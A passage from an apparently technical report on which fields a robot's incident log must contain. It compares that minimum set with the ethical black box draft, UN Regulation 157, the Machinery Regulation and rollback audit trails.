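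The rollback result has to come from each robot, because a central summary can be wrong. Qin and colleagues describe a failure in which the audit trail records a rollback while the new version is still installed. In their proposed fleet protocol, the central coordinator logs only the decision for the fleet, and the local logs of the programs that manage the robots are the authoritative record of what happened.

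Counting the remaining fields would be a poor substitute for this test. *EmbodiedGovBench*, by Qin and colleagues, proposes a score for how completely a robot's log shows who requested an action, who carried it out and which checks applied. In its kitchen example, a robot opens a restricted cabinet without approval, and the robot's log scores 0.6 because it has no entry for the permission check. This score can help compare systems, and the benchmark also counts missing links. But without the worker's view, H-17's record would still have 23 of its 24 fields, making it 96% complete, and an investigator could wrongly blame her.

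### The minimum set

A field belongs in the minimum set if, without it, the rest of the record can't distinguish between two explanations that call for different remedies. All 22 fields in the removal table meet this test. For example, if the new weights caused the accident, the developer has to retrain the policy, but if the interval caused it, changing one setting might be enough.

The record should also include the robot and tool entry. Removing the gripper's serial number would change nothing in this case, because the robot's forearm hit the porter, but that number was the main clue in the earlier example of the metal fingers. A single case can show that a field is necessary but not that it can always be left out, so developers should repeat the test on other accidents and near misses.

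Other fields are useful, but an investigator could manage without them:

- **Random seed.** It makes an exact replay easier, but the trace already shows which movement the policy proposed.
- **Release name.** The configuration hash already identifies the software.
- **The robot's stated reason for an action.** A message such as "path clear" would help the investigator find the sensor fault sooner, but the entry for people detected already shows it.
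- **Battery level and Wi-Fi strength.** The movement data would show a weak motor, and the sending and arrival times would show a slow network.
- **Training history and the software's release recommendation.** These may explain why version 8 behaved as it did and why the developer released it. The developer should keep them, but the robot does not need to record them.

A robot that keeps working after its recorder fails may have no record of its next accident. According to the copy on MarkLines, an automotive information site, UN Regulation 157 allows automated lane keeping to switch on only if its data recorder is working. If the recorder fails later, the system must immediately prompt the driver to take over. Under a similar rule, a hospital robot would have to stop safely by itself because it has no driver.

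### How existing records compare

Even combined, the five records and rules in the table below would not cover the minimum set. None has a field for the map H-17 was using or for the picture the remote worker saw. Some omissions reflect the purpose of the record or rule. Regulation 157, for example, allows automated lane keeping only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists, so recording nearby people matters less there than it does for a hospital robot.

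A draft European standard, prEN 50742, may add some detail on software changes. According to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft covers tracing logs and evidence collection, among other subjects, and maps to the Machinery Regulation. It concerns protection against corruption, meaning interference with a machine's software or data, so it is more likely to help with software versions and integrity than with a ward's approvals or a remote worker's view.

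The integrity row draws on Chen and Hynd, who list protection against tampering among the emerging UN expectations for automated-driving recorders. The audit-first column describes the trail that Qin and colleagues specify. Each entry in that trail contains the action, the robot capability it changed, the old and new versions, and a reason. The ethical black box column uses the field list that Winfield and colleagues drafted.

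| Minimum set | Ethical black box draft | UN Regulation 157 | Machinery Regulation | RoboLineage ticket | Audit-first rollback trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement proposed, permitted and made | Partly: demanded and actual positions, both optional | No: status flags only | Partly: safety decisions of "self-evolving" machines | No | No |
| Camera images and joint readings | Partly: optional, at low default rates | No | No | No | No |
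| Configuration hash, list and files | Partly: optional version number | Partly: software version | Partly: versions of safety software | Partly: policy hash | Partly: old and new versions |
| Robot, tool, site and map | Partly: robot's name, with optional serial number | No | No | No | No |
| Task instruction | Partly: optional text commands | No | No | No | No |
| People detected and active safety limit | Partly: optional sensor readings | No | Partly: through safety decisions, as above | No | No |
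| Standing approvals and their limits | No: names a responsible person only | No | No: the manufacturer's declaration is a separate document | Partly: approval state, without site or expiry | No |
| Holder of control | No | Yes: driver or system | No | No | No |
| Request, worker's view and answer | Partly: optional text commands and replies | Partly: requests to take over | No | No | No |
| Version changes and rollback results | No | No | Partly: uploads of safety software | Partly: version to return to | Partly: outcomes, but not the start of a trial or a check of loaded files |
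| Entry numbers, heartbeat, clocks and outside hash | Partly: two clock times and a weak checksum | Partly: timestamps, with tamper protection expected | Partly: evidence of software changes | Partly: content hashes | Partly: append-only by design, but in a ring buffer |
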